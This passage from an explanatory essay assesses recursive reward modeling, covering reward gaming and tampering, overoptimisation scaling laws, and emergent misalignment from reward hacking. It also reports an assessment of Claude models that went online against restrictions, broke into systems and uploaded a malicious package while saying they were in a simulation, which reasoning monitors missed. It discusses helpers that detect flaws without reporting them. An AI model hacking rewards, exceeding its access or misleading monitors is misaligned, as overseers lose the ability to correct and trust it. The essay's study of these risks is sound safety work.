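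Farquhar and colleagues also found that the source of the approval matters. When approval for a loan summary depended on a frozen model's decision after reading it, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. They warn that delegating approval to a stronger predictor could have a similar effect, since the predictor might detect the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without reporting the problem. A helper like M1 could fail in the same way if it learned to predict which papers would succeed instead of finding their flaws.

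Short-sighted training also has drawbacks. An agent that learns only plans its overseer can appreciate would probably not have found AlphaGo's move 37, and the method does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It removes training's incentive for longer schemes, but a model may still learn to optimise within its own reasoning, whatever the horizon of its training. Richard Ngo highlighted this risk when he questioned the value of such training in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), and *MONA* acknowledges it. Developers who chose short-sighted rewards for proposal 8 would therefore still have to inspect the agent for long-term goals.

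## Do agents exploit learned rewards, and can assisted evaluation keep up?

An agent trained on a learned reward tends to find whatever behaviour earns that reward, including behaviour the reward model scores highly by mistake. This is called reward hacking, and it has two forms.

In reward gaming, the agent exploits an error in the reward model. If the hotel's reward model has learned that apologetic replies please the manager, the agent may apologise to every guest, including those who wrote to say thank you. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. It might edit the manager's stored ratings, the reward model's code, or the reward value in the computer's memory. Leike and colleagues mention that players can run arbitrary code from inside the game *Super Mario World*, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score.

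A more accurate reward model would stop gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware. In 2018, Leike and colleagues were more worried about gaming. They thought it solvable in principle, but called the question of whether developers can overcome it in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They found the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived, but an agent that writes and runs code on its developers' machines has more opportunities to tamper than one that plays a video game.

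### Measuring exploitation

The clearest early demonstration of agents exploiting learned rewards came from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons while the agent trained. The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

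The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its actual score collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this decline depends on the amount of optimisation. They needed a true reward to compare with the learned one, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one.

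Their simplest method of optimisation was best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. The true reward *R* then followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* reflects how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.05, true reward climbs to 5 at *d* = 10, then falls back to 0 at *d* = 20. At that point all the optimisation has been wasted, and any more leaves the answers worse than they were at the start.

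These values show only the shape of the curve. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching *d* = 10 would take about 7 × 10⁴³ answers to each question. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the curve using runs of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. That successful prediction makes the formula more credible than one fitted afterwards.

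For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), in which the losses grow more slowly with distance. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. A larger agent exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one, but the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither agent could deliberately manipulate its reward model. They warn that their formulas may not hold for agents that can.

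The problem also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, newer methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

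### Reward hacking in recent models

An agent that games its reward may just do its job badly, as the over-apologetic hotel agent does. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying result. Language models that learned to cheat while training in coding environments the company used for its real products went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Coding environments usually reward programs for passing tests, so the result concerns rewards in general more than learned reward models. But it connects the two halves of Hubinger's analysis, because an error in the objective, which is a failure of outer alignment, may also change what the model is trying to do.

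It is unclear how generally reward hacking leads to broader misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found some of this effect outside Anthropic's own environments. By contrast, the model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways of cheating in unfamiliar environments, without becoming more broadly misaligned. One difference is that this experiment used reinforcement learning alone, while MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained their models on synthetic documents. Cheating may therefore lead to wider misbehaviour only under some conditions, which nobody has fully identified.

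Reward hacking persists, and Anthropic reports in its 2026 assessment of four security incidents that reducing it in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but one would expect such behaviour if AI graders had taken over much of the judging in training.

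### Correcting exploits as they appear

The obvious remedy is more feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much it helps. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter model in the human's role and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies very slow returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Letting *K* grow well beyond log *M* gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

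However, their theory assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers would turn out to matter. With online feedback, the manager keeps judging new samples, so the reward model has to be right only about the kinds of email the agent currently writes. Each correction makes it safe to train a little further.

There is decent evidence that online feedback limits reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With online feedback, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the score dropped, but the score then recovered.

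Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if developers split the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final reward rises by *βd* log *k*. With the invented values *α* = 1, *β* = 0.3 and *d* = 10, one round of reinforcement learning gives a true reward of about 3.1, and four rounds give about 7.3. The estimate assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because the predicted reward grows without limit as rounds are added.

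But online feedback comes after the agent acts, so the agent may already have sent an email it should never have written. Giving feedback also takes time, and an agent learning a task no person can do may need far more training than people can supervise.

The most serious limit is that the human has to notice the exploit. In most of the Atari experiments, the annotator was a program with access to the game's true score, so the agent could not fool it. When human contractors gave the feedback instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some contractors rewarded moves that looked promising, and the agents got stuck repeating them.

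Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More feedback from the same viewers would have made this worse, because every approving label would have rewarded the illusion. In their own experiments, Gao and colleagues define the large reward model's scores as the truth. Their curves therefore show how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not the additional error that arises when a human labeler is fooled.

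### Does assistance help people notice more?

Recursive reward modeling is meant to remove this limit by giving the human a helper that finds faults she would miss. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments with self-critiquing models, people given a model's written criticisms found 50% more flaws than people working alone.

Jan Leike, who was by then leading alignment work at OpenAI, discusses the result in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He found it surprisingly strong because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, and it made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He also suggests, as an explanation, that the people in the experiment may not have been very careful. If so, the experiment shows that a model can make up for people's inattention, but not that it can make up for their lack of ability, which recursive reward modeling also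 requires.

A helper might also detect a flaw and not report it. OpenAI's researchers estimated this by comparing how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. A large gap would mean that the model could detect flaws that it didn't report. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew, and Leike called that worrying.

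Anthropic's assessment is a more recent and more realistic case. During security exercises, Claude models that were supposed to have no internet access had been online and had broken into real systems. To find out whether this had happened elsewhere, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

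This is assisted evaluation on a scale that would be impossible without models. Rediscovering the known cases is a useful check on it, but weaker evidence that there was nothing else to find. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which also relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

The assessment also shows how a helper can fail. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because Claude's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's staff had at first made a similar mistake, putting too much weight on what Claude said it believed.

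Yet other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw each piece of evidence by itself, without the events leading up to it. A helper may therefore judge better if it sees what an agent did but not the agent's explanation of why. This would be easy to add to recursive reward modeling, but the helper would lose any honest information in the explanation.

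Leike accepts that people might be unable to evaluate some work even with a good assistant. In one of his hypothetical examples, training code plants a hidden weakness in a model purely by controlling the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong. He also discusses a model that can predict how a drug will affect the body but cannot explain why, so a person with an equally capable assistant still could not tell whether the drug was safe.

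Leike's answer is to reject any work without evidence that people can check. This is safe but throws away some correct answers, and a competitor who accepted them would have an advantage. Leike thinks this disadvantage matters less for alignment research, which does not compete in a market. It matters more under Hubinger's criterion of performance competitiveness, since the work people want from advanced AI presumably includes commercial work such as designing drugs.

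### Can anyone judge alignment research?

Leike planned to use recursive reward modeling to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, which depends on such research being easier to evaluate than to produce. He argued that if it isn't, that would be bad even for researchers who never use AI, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else to adopt the solution.

His main evidence from science was peer review. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, a paper may take over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks.

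*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement of alignment research directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then worked in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Discussing them and discarding judgements that a researcher did not hold with strong confidence raised this to 68%. The final test consists of 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and the estimated agreement on these is 77%.

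The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. The low scores overall are more informative, because even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

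These results count against letting a model judge research proposals by itself. They are weaker evidence against recursive reward modeling, in which the model only has to point out flaws that a person can confirm. A reviewer with poor taste can still spot a missing control group. The test also doesn't compare judging a proposal with writing one, which is what Leike's claim is about.

The human figures may matter more. If experts agree on barely half of their first impressions, a reward model trained on those impressions will learn a lot of noise. But some of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a helper could point out. Baig and colleagues attribute other disagreements to different views about whether a technique would work, and settling these may require running the experiment.

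### Do errors accumulate?

Even if help improves human judgement at one level, a helper's mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train, and so on over many levels. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this happens. They suggest that if the errors stay within a fixed bound, one could argue for the safety of the whole chain by mathematical induction, showing that the first agent is aligned and that each aligned agent makes the next one aligned.

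Without such a bound, small losses compound. If each level preserves 95% of what people wanted from the level before, and nothing corrects the errors, ten levels preserve about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Leike and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the errors. The first is to use several helpers. If three helpers each err 5% of the time, independently, and the majority decides, the group errs only about 0.7% of the time, and ten levels then preserve about 93%. But helpers that come from the same model, or learned from the same data, will often make the same mistakes. If all three always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help and the figure is 60% again. The second is to train agents specifically to find and counteract mistakes. This could also catch shared errors if these agents are different enough from the helpers.

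The calculation may still be too optimistic, because it treats errors as accidents. Training rewards an agent for finding whatever its judges get wrong, just as the Atari agents found loopholes in a frozen reward model. A helper that is right about 95% of ordinary papers may be right about far fewer papers by an agent trained against its judgement. Developers would therefore have to measure each helper on the output of the agent it is helping to judge, rather than on ordinary work.

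Leike's later essay suggests doing this by evaluating each helper's contribution separately, using the checked helpers to evaluate the harder task, and continuing to sample the system's work after release. A person can check helpers at the lowest levels unaided, but at higher levels she needs other helpers to do so, and her confidence in them depends on the checks made at lower levels.
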